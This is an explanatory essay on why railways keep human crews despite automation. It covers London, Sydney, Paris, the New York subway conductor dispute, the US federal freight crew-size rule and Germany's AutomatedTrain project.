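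In its analysis, TfL was less negative about converting a line during a planned upgrade, which it considered "reasonable value for money". That assessment included benefits to passengers, such as safety and reliability, that do not appear in TfL's accounts. Converting the Waterloo & City line, which has only four platforms and five trains, would lose money but offer large passenger benefits.

The government still required TfL, under a June 2021 funding settlement, to work towards converting at least one line to GoA3 (driverless trains with an attendant aboard) if it could find a viable business case. The Department for Transport led the study, with technical help from TfL and advice from Paris. On 21 November 2024 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, announced that work should stop because driverless trains "would cost billions of pounds on each line", according to The Independent's *TfL axes plans for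 driverless trains across London Underground*.

Later estimates are much higher than £7 billion. *The cost of driverless tube trains*, a forum thread by CyclingSid (2025), relays the mayor's figures of £4.4 billion for the Bakerloo line, £10 billion for the Central line and £4.9 billion for the Piccadilly line. A forum thread is a weak source, and these figures may not be comparable with the £7 billion, which ASLEF described as an addition to the cost of upgrading the lines. The newer totals probably include much of the upgrade itself.

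### A worked example from Sydney

In Sydney, the state government chose to convert an existing railway to Bankstown into part of a driverless metro. According to a simple calculation in The Conversation, the line would need about 100 drivers to run 1,900 services a week. Each would cost A$150,000 a year, including overheads, so running without them would save about A$15 million a year.

The conversion would cost about A$1 billion, of which The Conversation attributes A$500 million solely to making the trains driverless. For example, five of the line's station platforms were sharply curved and had to be adapted for platform doors. If the government could earn 5 percent a year on that A$500 million elsewhere, spending it on the conversion gives up A$25 million a year in returns, and the project makes a net loss of A$10 million a year.

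The same figures help explain why new lines are different. At 5 percent, saving A$15 million a year justifies up to A$300 million of capital spending. On a new line with straight platforms and modern signalling, going driverless could easily add less than that to the cost.

The calculation's A$500 million excludes train storage, control systems and power upgrades, and its A$25 million does not account for equipment wearing out. Repaying A$500 million over 30 years at 5 percent interest would cost about A$33 million a year.

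It also leaves out the benefits of more frequent and reliable service, which could be large. The line would run about 99,000 services a year, so a benefit of about A$100 per service would close the A$10 million gap. If each train carried 200 people who valued their time at A$15 an hour (both illustrative figures), each passenger would have to save about two minutes.

That is plausible outside the rush hour. If trains came every five minutes instead of every ten, the average wait would fall by two and a half minutes. In the rush hour, running trains every four minutes instead of every five would cut it by only about 30 seconds. Fewer delays would help at any time of day.

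But a railway with drivers could provide some of this too. By The Conversation's figures, a driver costs about A$150 per service, so the government could run extra off-peak trains for that plus energy and maintenance, without rebuilding any platforms. Savings on drivers alone would cover the conversion only if the city wanted about 3,200 services a week. Including the missing benefits changes the conversion from a clear loss to a close call, and whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how many more trains Sydney would run.

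Stéphane Maillet, who heads transport systems at Île-de-France Mobilités, told RATP Dev that the choice of whether to automate a line depends mainly on capacity and how complex the line is to run. Siemens says Paris's unattended line 14 can run trains 85 seconds apart, or about 42 an hour. A busy line can use that capacity all day, but a quiet suburban line may not need it.

### Washington, Los Angeles and Honolulu

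The United States has few unattended metro lines, but it shows the same split between new and old lines. Honolulu opened its Skyline without drivers three years ago and extended it in 2025. Its project director told the Associated Press that automation had not caused a single crash or injury (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*).

Los Angeles is also planning a driverless line, in a new tunnel under the Santa Monica Mountains, with platform doors and shorter, more frequent trains. Officials have voted to recommend the project, which is now under environmental review. The city's existing subway under the same mountains has drivers.

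Washington is the only one of the three planning a conversion. In April 2026 its metro board backed a nearly $1 billion plan to upgrade the Red Line, including barriers between the platforms and the tracks. Trains could run without anyone in the cab from 2033 at the earliest. Financing $1 billion at 5 percent costs $50 million a year, enough to pay about 330 train operators an illustrative $150,000 each. Savings on wages alone may therefore not justify the plan. The barriers would also address Washington's persistent trouble with people getting onto the tracks, as WTOP News' *Metro plans to add platform doors, barriers to Red Line* (2026) reports.

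When Washington's metro opened 50 years ago, its trains drove themselves between stations with an operator aboard. In 2009 a collision on the Red Line killed nine people. Federal investigators blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling that keeps trains apart. The metro then switched off automatic driving, although this was a separate system, and did not restore it on the Red Line until 2024. The metro's chief executive, Randy Clarke, says the crash "paralyzed" plans for further automation.

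A driverless line can still shut down. Jacksonville's small driverless Skyway is about to stop running indefinitely because of budget cuts, and Memphis closed its automated monorail years ago. Both systems saved the cost of drivers but still had to pay their other costs.

### Poor returns or weak competition?

Most old lines keep their drivers mainly because converting them is a poor investment. In London, the technology works and the government wanted driverless trains, but TfL would have lost most of the money it spent on conversion. The evidence from Sydney is more mixed, but it also suggests that savings on drivers' wages alone rarely justify rebuilding a working railway.

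Regulation is partly to blame because it adds to the cost. Britain's rail regulator would require platform doors on a new line like the Docklands Light Railway (DLR), which has run with attendants instead of drivers since the 1980s. The DLR itself is allowed to operate without the doors because it is older than the requirement. But the requirement addresses a real danger. As the DLR has become busier, its attendants have started working from the front of the train at peak times to manage the risk at platforms, even though its busiest stations handle only 28 percent as many passengers as the Underground's busiest. London would probably need the doors even if the regulator required only that unattended trains be as safe as the current ones.

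Weak competition explains less of why old lines keep their drivers. Baruch Feigenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that favours automation, told McMurray that "the transit world is where innovation goes to die". But Paris's metro faces no more competition on its tracks than London's does, yet Paris has converted two lines and started on a third. Paris had easier tunnels, at least on line 1, and a regional authority willing to pay, while TfL had to raise more than 70 percent of its funding from fares. RATP Group also had an unusual incentive, because converting lines successfully at home helps it win contracts abroad.

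Some conversions stall even though they would benefit the city as a whole. On the Waterloo & City line, passengers would get most of the benefits, while TfL would pay for the work. A company with competitors might recover some of that value by attracting more riders, but a public metro usually needs a government to cover the difference. Operators can also miss the cheapest time to convert. TfL is buying 94 new trains for the Piccadilly line, but it cancelled the line's signalling upgrade for lack of government money, so it cannot combine the two jobs as Paris did.

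Washington is the operator most likely to have passed up a good return. It already owned a system for automatic driving, which had not caused the 2009 crash, but left it off for about fifteen years. A metro that could lose passengers to a rival would have had more reason to turn it back on sooner. David King, an urban planning researcher at Arizona State University, suggests another reason for the delay: the public tolerates less failure from governments than from private companies. The two explanations are compatible, because managers with no competitors face little penalty for being too cautious and a severe one for a second crash.

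## When do labour agreements keep staff on automated trains?

London kept its drivers mainly because removing them would have lost money. New York could make a much cheaper change, running trains without conductors, but has not managed to. The signalling on the subway's L and 7 lines can drive the trains, yet each train still carries an operator in the cab and a conductor who works the doors, according to Reinvent Albany's *Please veto A4873/S4091, prohibiting MTA use of one-person train operation* (2025), a letter from four policy and business groups. The dispute is only about the conductor, so every train would still have a driver even if management won completely.

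Outside New York, trains normally run with a driver and no conductor, which is called one-person train operation. NYU Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways* reports that of more than 400 subway and commuter lines in 36 cities, fewer than 6.25 percent use two-person crews. Paris began dropping the second crew member in 1968, Chicago did so in 1998 and Boston in 2012.

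The Citizens Budget Commission, a watchdog group that signed the letter, estimates the savings at $442 million a year. *The Price Is Wrong* (2022), a Streetsblog NYC article on a cost comparison by the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), gives $221 million. The MTA, the state agency that runs the subway, already operates some one-person trains on the A, G, M and 5 lines and on the short shuttle lines. Putting conductors back on those trains would cost up to $10 million a year, so the MTA is getting somewhere between 2 and 5 percent of the possible savings.

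### How the contract blocks it

The MTA cannot simply remove conductors because it has agreed to limit one-person trains. Its 1994 settlement with Local 100 of the Transport Workers Union (TWU) allowed them only off-peak and only if they were shorter than 300 feet, about four cars, according to Workers World's *TWU Local 100 fights for jobs & riders' safety* (2006), an article in a socialist newspaper that sided with the union.

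In 2005 the MTA removed conductors from L trains, although its agreement with the union limited one-person operation. The dispute went to arbitration, in which a neutral outsider decides whether one side has broken the contract. Newman (2006) reports that the arbitrator, Richard Adelman, ordered the conductors back that August and ruled in February 2006 that the MTA's plan to stop using them would violate the agreement. Officials had testified that the trains would be safe with one operator, but the agreement's limit applied whether or not they were.

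The MTA can't remove conductors by waiting for the contract to expire either. Local 100's contract had expired in December 2005, but New York's Taylor Law, which governs public-sector labour relations, keeps the old terms in force until the two sides agree on new ones. The same law bars subway workers from striking. A strike ban weakens a union in most disputes, but Local 100 doesn't need to strike here because the conductors stay if the two sides don't reach an agreement.

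The MTA dismissed Adelman in 2013, and the union disputed the MTA's right to do so, according to *MTA dismisses arbitrator for pro-TWU rulings* (2013), a post on the transit blog Second Avenue Sagas. A new arbitrator would still have had to apply the same agreement.

### The year the conductor had a price

The union nearly gave up its veto in the 2008 contract talks. It tentatively agreed to one-person trains on the L and 7 in return for a few concessions, such as an extra $2 an hour for operators working alone, according to Empire Center's *MTA-TWU contract*, a commentary from a think tank that favours looser work rules. The MTA then withdrew its request. Grynbaum (2009) reported in the New York Times that the agency expected the union to give ground on health care in return, but an arbitration panel found "no evidence" of any such trade, and the MTA got neither one-person trains nor the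 health care concession.

It also argued that the deal had become a bad one. The union had raised the premium it wanted from $2 to $4 an hour, and the plan required 40 new supervisors. Empire Center put a conductor's pay at $21 an hour, so with a $4 premium the MTA would have saved $17 for every hour a train ran without a conductor, or about $35,000 a year for each full-time post. If each supervisor cost $100,000 a year (an illustrative figure), the MTA would have had to eliminate about 113 conductor posts to break even.

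Two busy lines could easily have met that threshold, but not at once, because the MTA would have been paying the premium while still employing conductors it no longer needed. Empire Center concedes that the deal might have cost money at first but calls the refusal shortsighted. That seems right, because the saving would have grown as conductors retired.

The MTA has found no such offer since. It asked to expand one-person operation in about 2012 and again in 2023. TWU Local 100's *Highlights of Your New Contract*, a flyer for the 2023 deal, lists the second request among the management demands the union defeated. The MTA was seeking that concession from a union whose lobbying had just helped win it a state bailout, according to TWU Local 100's *Leadership Discusses Record-High $870 Million Contract With Members Across the Transit System*.

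### The veto and the 2026 talks

In 2025 the union sought a state law requiring a conductor on nearly every subway train. The legislature passed the bill by 144 votes to 0 in the Assembly and 57 to 2 in the Senate (Lassen, 2025, *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December. She objected to the cost, and she stated in her veto message that one-person operation "is safe" (Streetsblog, *Hochul Vetoed Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*).

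John Samuelsen, the TWU's international president, called the veto "futile". Local 100's president, John Chiarello, cited the contract, which "prohibits the further unilateral expansion" of one-person trains. The MTA can still expand them if it buys the union's consent, as it nearly did in 2008. If the bill had become law, the MTA would have had to persuade the legislature to change it, however much it offered the conductors.

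That contract expired in May 2026. WNYC's *Transit workers vs. Gov. Kathy Hochul* reports that the union entered the talks wanting to keep two-person crews and ran a television advertisement attacking Hochul, who was seeking re-election. On 4 November, the day after the election, Samuelsen wrote to Chiarello that the local's "very clear leverage" had "evaporated". The Chief's *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract over concessions* (2026) reports that the MTA had opened by demanding that workers pay 12 percent towards health care, up from 2 percent, and also wanted to curb absenteeism.

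Chiarello reached a tentative deal with raises of 4 and 4.5 percent over two years. The union's executive committee rejected it on 20 November, the first such rejection in the local's 92 years, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026). Two union sources attributed the rejection to the deal's tougher penalties for chronic absence. Chiarello put the deal to the larger executive board anyway, but The Chief considered approval unlikely and said talks might not resume until the new year. As of 25 November, New York had no new contract, and the Taylor Law kept the old limits on one-person trains in place.

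### Does the conductor make the train safer?

The union's case for keeping conductors is about full-length trains. In an open letter from about 2012, published by HuffPost, Samuelsen and two clergymen acknowledged that the MTA already ran four-car trains without conductors. On longer trains, they argued, passengers would face more risk getting on and off, evacuations would be harder and more dangerous, and people would have more trouble finding help. A full train can hold more than 3,000 people, according to Workers World, and one operator would have to lead them all out of a tunnel.

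The MTA's answer to the concern about doors was a television screen in the cab, which let the operator check that everyone was clear before closing them. Defenders of one-person trains also point to the cities that already run them. Samuelsen replies that "there's no subway system in the world like the NYC subway system". Pedestrian Observations' *New York Isn't Special* (2025), a post on a transit research blog, disputes that claim. New York's longest trains are 183 metres long, compared with 220 metres on one of the RER lines in Paris. London's trains are more crowded at their peak, and line 1 of the Paris metro has curves about as tight as New York's.

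These comparisons are good evidence against the claim that New York is unique, but weaker evidence that trains can be evacuated safely without conductors. Counting the cities that manage without conductors doesn't show how many people a conductor would have helped in a rare emergency on a packed train, and a screen for watching the doors doesn't help once a train is stuck in a tunnel. New York's own one-person trains can't settle the question, because the MTA runs them short or at quiet times, when a conductor matters least. Injury records from Boston or Chicago, from before and after each city dropped its conductors, would be better evidence.

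*The $442 Million Question*, from the free-market think tank Manhattan Institute, finds "little to no evidence" that two-person crews make subways safer. That is fair, but we would also expect little evidence if nobody had looked closely at rare emergencies. The burden of proof is still on the union, because other large cities have run one-person trains for a long time, and someone in London or Paris would probably have noticed by now if they were much more dangerous.

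### How Paris got consent

Paris removed drivers from line 1 by agreement with staff, a bigger step than the one New York is stuck on. RATP needed three staff agreements and two amendments to carry out the project without disrupting service, according to Île-de-France Mobilités' progress report *Comité ligne 1* (February 2012). At that point, 18 driverless trains were running among the crewed ones. RATP planned to run the line fully automatically at night from March, at weekends from July and all the time by December.

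Unusually, 95 percent of the line's drivers had qualified only recently. RATP planned to move them to other lines as the driverless trains arrived, so it never had to find places for all of them at once. The choice of drivers probably made this easier. New drivers have little seniority to lose and can expect a long career on another line, so they have less reason to fight the move than someone who has spent twenty years earning the best shifts on line 1.

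RATP also created jobs for 42 operations supervisors and 16 line assistants, adding to the staff who deal with problems on the line. The progress report lists 144 days of training for newly qualified supervisors and 111 days for experienced ones. It is unclear how many of these posts, if any, went to former drivers.

A promise to redeploy everyone limits how fast an operator can automate. Suppose a metro has 2,500 drivers and 4 percent of them leave each year (both illustrative figures). That opens 100 vacancies a year, so redeploying the 200 drivers from one line takes two years, even if the operator hires nobody from outside. If the operator converted two such lines at once, it would need four years to place all 400 drivers, and would have to pay those still waiting even though they had no trains to drive.

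This arithmetic is relevant to an unconfirmed story that RATP made an unwritten deal with its unions to automate only one line at a time. RATP has converted its old lines one after another, which fits the story, but it also had practical reasons that could explain the sequence without a deal. For example, it was transferring line 1's old trains to line 4, and had moved 13 of them by February 2012. The progress report mentions only the formal agreements, though an unwritten deal would be unlikely to appear in it.

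New York could phase out its conductors in much the same way. Andrew Rein, president of the Citizens Budget Commission, expects the savings to come as conductors retire or move to other jobs, according to the NYU Marron Institute. Some could become train operators, whose listed rate under the last contract was $43.72 an hour, about 15 percent more than a conductor's $38.16. Phasing out the job this way would protect current conductors but leave Local 100 with fewer members, a bargain that mine unions have accepted but Local 100 so far has not.

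### What Section 13(c) protects

American law makes part of the Paris bargain a condition of federal transit grants. Section 13(c) of the Urban Mass Transportation Act of 1964 requires a transit agency seeking a grant to have arrangements, certified as fair by the Department of Labor, to protect the workers whom the project affects. Congress passed the provision when cities were using federal money to take over failing private bus companies, whose workers feared losing their bargaining rights under public ownership.

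The arrangements must preserve rights under existing labour contracts and allow collective bargaining to continue. They must also protect individual employees "against a worsening of their positions", give those who lose their jobs priority in rehiring, and provide paid retraining. Many arrangements make up a displaced worker's lost pay for up to six years. If New York used a federal grant to upgrade a line and then moved its conductors to worse-paid work, they could claim compensation.

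Section 13(c) protects people who already have jobs, but it does not ban automation or set the size of a crew. An agency can keep every conductor on full pay and leave each post empty when its holder retires. Philadelphia, Chicago and Boston, for example, all dropped their conductors after 1964, and the newer systems in Washington, San Francisco and Atlanta never had them. The MTA and PATH, a smaller railway between New York and New Jersey, are the only American subway operators that still use two-person crews. All of these agencies depend on federal grants.

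Section 13(c) matters more when the labour contract already contains a crew clause. Existing contract rights must survive a federal grant, so an agency can't use a federally funded project to get around the clause. In New York, Local 100's contract prevents crew cuts, and Section 13(c) makes that contract harder to evade.

### Do driverless lines escape strikes?

Politicians sometimes want driverless trains because they expect them to end strikes, as Boris Johnson's supporters did in London. This expectation is partly justified. During the French pension strikes of December 2019, the driverless lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the Paris metro was closed or ran only at rush hour.

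Running without drivers also makes it easier to add trains at short notice. On the evening of 9 January 2012, an incident disrupted the RER A, a busy regional line that runs parallel to line 1. Between 8.15 and 10 p.m., line 1 ran 32 trains instead of the scheduled 16. The line still used some crewed trains, but RATP did not have to find a driver for each extra train.

An unattended line still needs staff, however, and they can strike too. Controllers have to respond when a train stops in a tunnel, and the service cannot run safely for long without maintenance staff. In December 2019, the same month as the Paris strikes, staff on Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain threatened a three-day walkout that would have shut the system, and called it off only after a last-minute deal. On GoA3 lines, attendants can also stop the service by striking, much as drivers can.

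Automation reduces the number of people who can stop the trains. A line with 40 controllers is easier to keep open during a strike than one with 200 drivers, if managers are trained to fill in, and a raise for 40 people costs less than a raise for 200. But controllers are harder to replace than drivers. If RATP's 144 days of training are per person, it could not train substitutes during a strike. An operator that automates to reduce its dependence on drivers may therefore end up paying high wages to a smaller group of controllers.

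The right to strike can also protect jobs on crewed railways. The Taylor Law's ban on strikes does not cover workers on the Long Island Rail Road, which the MTA also runs. Five of their unions struck in May 2026 and won raises without giving up any work rules (Vesey, 2026, *LIRR workers ratify new contract following strike*). Subway workers have kept their conductors without the right to strike, so that right is not the only thing that keeps crews on trains.

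### Blocking a change or naming its price

New York meets the test for a binding constraint, at least for the conductor. The MTA has asked for the change repeatedly, other cities have shown that it works, and the governor considers it safe. If the clause disappeared, the agency could start with the L and 7, for which it had bought suitable cars by 2009. The main complication is that the union was willing for a time in 2009, and management walked away.

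Even if Local 100 dropped every objection, the MTA would still face the kind of rebuilding that made conversion a poor investment in London, so the same clause is not what keeps the driver in the cab.

In Paris the unions affected the cost and pace of automation. RATP paid for training and new posts, and it moved drivers only as fast as other lines could take them. It could afford to do this and protect every driver's job because staff savings were only part of what it wanted. Automation also increased Line 1's capacity and reliability. Suncor was in a similar position with its mine trucks, which can work longer hours without drivers.

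New York's conductors are harder to buy out because nearly all the benefit of removing them comes from saving their wages. The MTA can share that saving with the remaining operators, as it nearly did in 2008, but offering the conductors more generous terms delays any saving. A labour agreement is therefore most likely to block automation when the main purpose of automating is to cut jobs, and when the old terms stay in force until the union agrees to change them.

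## Why do main-line freight trains still carry crews?

Labour agreements are a barrier to removing crews on America's big freight railroads, as they are on New York's subway. They already kept one-person trains off all the largest railroads, known as Class I, before the government set any minimum crew size, according to *FRA Crew Size Rule*, an article by Vantuono in the trade magazine Railway Age. Since June 2024, a federal rule has also required two people on most trains.

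The engineer drives, while the conductor is in charge of the train as a whole, keeps track of its cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit appeals court ruling that upheld the crew-size rule. Railroads now want the option of one-person crews. Running trains with nobody aboard is a more distant goal, but the dispute over the second crew member affects how much a railroad would have to prove before removing the last one.

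### From Lac-Mégantic to a federal rule

In July 2013 an oil train derailed and exploded in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people and forcing 2,000 to evacuate. Its only crew member had parked it on a slope for the night with too few hand brakes set, and it rolled away with nobody aboard.

The disaster made one-person crews a political issue, though it was weak evidence against them. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. A second person might have set more brakes or noticed the mistake, but a two-person crew can also fail to secure a train properly.

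The following month, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety in the United States, asked an advisory committee to study crew size. The committee's working group could not agree on recommendations. Meanwhile, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, where several crew members helped keep the fire under control. In March 2016 the FRA proposed requiring two people on most trains, but admitted that it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were more dangerous.

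The agency withdrew the proposal in May 2019. It said that its accident data did not establish that one-person trains were less safe, and that a crew rule would hold back automation. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. In 2021 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the withdrawal, ruling that the FRA had in effect authorised one-person trains nationwide without proposing to do so or justifying it.

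The FRA proposed a new rule in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favour. That percentage reflects who chose to comment more than how large the risk is. Lassen (2024) reported in *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)* that the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the big railroads' trade group, called the final rule "unfounded and unnecessary" when the agency issued it in April 2024. Six railroads and two trade associations sued, and the Eleventh Circuit ruled against them two to one on 11 August 2026.

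### How the rule works

The default crew is two people, but the second doesn't have to sit in the cab. eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), the official online text of the rule, sets out how a railroad can drop to one person, depending on its size, cargo and history.

| Freight operation | What the railroad needs for a one-person crew |
|---|---|
| Small or regional railroad that was already doing it by June 2022 | Written notice and safety measures, even with hazardous cargo |
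| Small or regional railroad starting now, without the most hazardous cargo | Written notice and safety measures |
| Small or regional railroad starting now, with the most hazardous cargo | FRA approval |
| Class I railroad | FRA approval |

The safety measures include a working radio and an alerter, which sounds an alarm and then stops the train if the engineer shows no sign of activity. The railroad also needs written procedures for emergencies such as a derailment, a chemical leak, or an ambulance waiting at a crossing the train has blocked. The rule has separate exceptions for some passenger trains, work trains and trains loading at mines.

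To win approval, a railroad must list every task in running the train and say which person or machine will do it. It must also assess the hazards, both when the equipment works and when it fails, and show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than with two people. The public gets 60 days to comment, and the FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition. If approved, the railroad must report every year on its accidents and on each time it unexpectedly lost contact with a train.

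Railroads see little chance of approval by this route. The AAR argued that under the 2022 proposal no Class I railroad could ever expect approval. The FRA responded by allowing qualitative risk assessments instead of requiring quantitative ones, but its lawyer still told the Eleventh Circuit that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

The rule shifted the burden of proof to the railroads. In 2019 the FRA treated the lack of evidence against one-person crews as a reason not to regulate crew size. By 2024 it wanted a railroad to show that one-person crews were safe before using them. Serious accidents are rare, so whichever side has to prove its case will struggle.

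### What the evidence shows

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), which explains the agency's final rule, cites a 41 percent rise in the rate of accidents caused by human error, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. But nearly all American freight trains had two people aboard throughout that period, so the figures cannot show that one-person crews are worse, and they give little support for two-person crews. They may show that railways need more care.

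The agency also relied on six research reports that describe how engineers and conductors share information, catch each other's mistakes and cope with fatigue. None measured whether trains with two-person crews have fewer accidents.

The case for a second person is stronger once a train has stopped in the wrong place. Somebody has to set hand brakes, inspect the cars or uncouple them to open a blocked crossing. An engineer working alone would have to leave the locomotive to do this, but safety rules forbid relying on air brakes to hold an unattended train. Commenters also told the FRA that a second person had saved lives. In one case, a young child stayed on the track despite the horn and bell, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine and got the child's attention.

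How much a conductor helps depends on the train. Some Class I trains are now nearly three miles long, so a conductor walking at three miles an hour needs about an hour to reach the last car. A colleague in a pickup truck could get there sooner if a road runs nearby. The Indiana Rail Road has used trucks this way for some of its trains and has run others with one person and no truck. It began one-person operation in 1997, but it is a 250-mile regional railroad and told the FRA that these trains carried a single, non-hazardous commodity.

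Railroads also cite Europe, where one driver often runs a freight train alone. The FRA replied that European freight trains average only about 40 cars, that European regulators require a device similar to an alerter, and that dispatchers there can operate signals and switches remotely, so the driver presumably has less need to climb down. These are good reasons to attach conditions to one-person trains, but weaker reasons to want a second person on an American train that meets them.

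Railroads say positive train control, the automatic override that Congress required, already covers much of the conductor's safety role. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) counts eight of the conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform, and says the system governs operations on only about 42 percent of the network.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the safety record of one-person trains. In 2019 the FRA knew of no accident involving a one-person crew that a second person would have prevented. That is mildly reassuring, but few such trains were running. At the 2022 rate, a hypothetical railroad covering 500,000 train miles a year would have about two human-error accidents in three years, too few to show whether crew size made a difference.

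### Why the court upheld it

Judge Robin Rosenbaum, joined by Judge Embry Kidd, held that the FRA did not need statistical proof. Congress told the agency to make safety its highest priority and to issue rules "as necessary", which the majority read as letting the agency decide what to regulate and when. The FRA could therefore rely on research, testimony and its own predictions. The majority reasoned that waiting for enough crashes to provide statistical proof would defeat the purpose of a preventive rule.

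Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, objecting that the FRA had reached opposite conclusions in 2019 and 2024 from largely the same material. The agency said circumstances had changed, citing longer trains, more human error and unfamiliar technology. Branch replied that the study the agency cited on train length covered 2008 to 2017, that its source on new technology dated from 2009, and that the agency had linked none of these trends to crew size. The majority answered that the 2019 decision was no longer agency policy once the Ninth Circuit had thrown it out, and that the FRA had explained its change of position anyway.

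The judges also disagreed about labour costs. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork and equipment. It left out the wages that railroads could have saved by dropping conductors, because railroads could still apply for permission to do so. The majority accepted this and dismissed the claim that the FRA would never grant permission as "speculation and innuendo". It also noted that the FRA's 2016 estimate of up to $27.7 million for a stricter rule had included only about $2 million for extra crew members.

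The dissent is more convincing on cost. Spread over ten years, $6.6 million would pay for fewer than ten conductors at an illustrative $100,000 a year each, but the rule covers the national freight network. If the FRA expects two-person crews to remain the norm, it should also expect railroads to keep paying for them. Even a railroad that wins approval has to pay both crew members while it waits for the decision.

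The majority had an easier task on safety, because a court reviewing a regulation asks only whether the agency's reasoning was sensible. The court's approval is therefore weak evidence that a two-person crew is safer than a one-person crew.

### What about a train with nobody aboard?

The approval process covers only one-person crews. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, its older regulations never explicitly required a human operator, but their drafters assumed there would be one. To run an autonomous train with no crew, a railroad would need a waiver from the two-person rule, plus another waiver or a change in the law wherever its technology did not fit an older regulation. The agency also maintains that the rule does not "regulate autonomous operations", which is hard to reconcile with the need for a waiver.

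Remote-controlled trains are exempt. The operator typically wears a transmitter strapped to the chest and can drive the locomotive while walking beside it, throwing switches or riding on a car. Most of this work happens in yards and at customers' sites. The FRA had planned to attach conditions to one-person remote operation but decided that existing standards covered the danger, because they require the equipment to detect an operator who falls over or stops responding. The cab can therefore be empty, but a person is still driving, and the exemption does not allow a railroad to hand the controls to software.

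Repealing the rule would probably not bring crewless freight trains soon. Before June 2024 there was no federal minimum crew size, and Class I railroads still ran every main-line train with at least two people. Repeal would leave their labour agreements in place, so the railroads would have to change those too. Even then, a railroad would need a system that could handle the emergencies a crew now deals with. The FRA wrote in 2024 that no American railroad had made the case that it had such a system, and that none had sought to adopt the driverless system Rio Tinto runs in Australia.

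Freight railroads compete with trucks, so weak competition is a poor explanation for why they keep crews. An AAR-commissioned study suggested that automation could cut trucking companies' costs by about 29 percent, which would put pressure on railroads to cut their own. Railroads have mostly responded to cost pressure by running longer trains. A two-person crew on a 150-car train is one person for every 75 cars, so removing the crew saves little per car, whereas a mine truck needs a driver for every load.

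### Wagons that drive themselves

Some start-ups want to run very short trains. A single self-propelled wagon could leave when a customer needed it, but a crew of two for each wagon would cost too much, so the idea depends on removing the crew.

Parallel Systems, a California company, builds battery-powered rail vehicles that carry containers and can travel in convoys. In early 2025 the FRA approved a phased trial on two short lines in Georgia. Regular commercial service would need further permission.

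The St. Louis company Intramotev sells a battery-powered wagon, the TugVolt, that can travel alone, pull other wagons or ride in an ordinary train. Its customers have so far used the wagons where federal rail regulation does not apply, such as closed loops at mines and mills. In November 2026 the company announced a project on a railroad owned by the city of Columbia, Missouri. Progressive Railroading's *Intramotev to develop first federally regulated case for autonomous rail cars* reports that a $16 million federal grant will pay for two TugVolts and for track improvements. The first wagon should arrive in early to mid-2027 and run between a freight yard and local customers. The second will let the pair help maintain the track, including spreading stone under 36,000 new ties.

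The project is small, but it should give Intramotev its first safety record under FRA oversight. The railroad has a 21-mile main route and two locomotives, dating from 1965 and 1979. Tim Luchini, Intramotev's chief executive, hopes to make the project a template for more than 600 other short lines. Short lines are a sensible place to start because they have little traffic and can't easily afford new locomotives.

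It is less clear whether the project will test the crew rule. The TugVolt is planned for terminal and switching work, and the FRA's *Compliance Guide Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) confirms that the two-person minimum does not apply to switching. But when the FRA proposed the rule in 2022, it treated remote-controlled trips between yards and customers' sites as train movements, not switching. If it takes the same view of the TugVolt, the wagon will need either a human remote operator or a waiver. A waiver would be the more important precedent because it would show what evidence the agency accepts for an autonomous vehicle with nobody aboard.

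### Why an open main line is hard

Many European freight trains already have only a driver, so full automation would mean removing the last crew member. Unlike a metro, which is protected by tunnels and platform doors, a main line has level crossings, farm animals and falling trees, and freight trains often share it with faster passenger trains. An automated system has to detect obstacles, tell if they are on the train's own track, and either sound the horn or brake. It also has to ignore harmless objects, because a train that braked for every person on a platform could not keep to its timetable.

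Higher speeds make all of this harder because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. With steady braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, a train needs about 90 metres to stop from 40 km/h, 550 metres from 100 km/h and 1,400 metres from 160 km/h. Heavy freight trains generally brake less hard. A fair test would still compare the equipment with a driver instead of requiring that it never hit anything.

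Even automatic driving with a driver in the cab, known as GoA2, is new on many main lines. In March 2026 Siemens ran the first automated train on a Nordic main line equipped with the standard European signalling system. Railway News' *Siemens Mobility Completes GoA2 ETCS Stops with High Accuracy in Finland* (2026) reports that on a 19 km line, the train stopped from 100 km/h to within 30 to 80 cm of its target. Accurate stopping doesn't relieve the driver of watching the track, which is the hardest part of the job.

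### What AutomatedTrain showed

Germany's AutomatedTrain project took on that job for trains moving at low speed. Nine partners, including Siemens and parts of the national railway, Deutsche Bahn, worked on it from July 2023 to September 2026, with about €42 million from the federal economy ministry. They presented the results in Berlin on 8 September 2026.

*AutomatedTrain SystemComponents*, a page from Deutsche Bahn's digital rail programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, says that drivers are in short supply and that the project was meant to free them from moving empty trains in and out of storage. This aim was narrower than driverless passenger or freight service.

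The partners fitted similar sensors to two passenger trains. One, a Siemens Mireo, received a command from a control centre, checked its systems and drove from a siding to a platform with no driver, at up to 40 km/h. It could then return and park itself. It compared its sensor readings with a digital map so that it would not mistake a signal post for an obstacle. If something was on its track, it could sound the horn, brake or alert the control centre.

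The other train, from Stuttgart's suburban network, ran on real lines, but its obstacle-detection software worked only in "shadow mode", recording what it detected without controlling the train. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), the project's handbook, states that the Mireo's driverless testing took place at Siemens' test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath. So the project never tested driverless operation on an ordinary railway.

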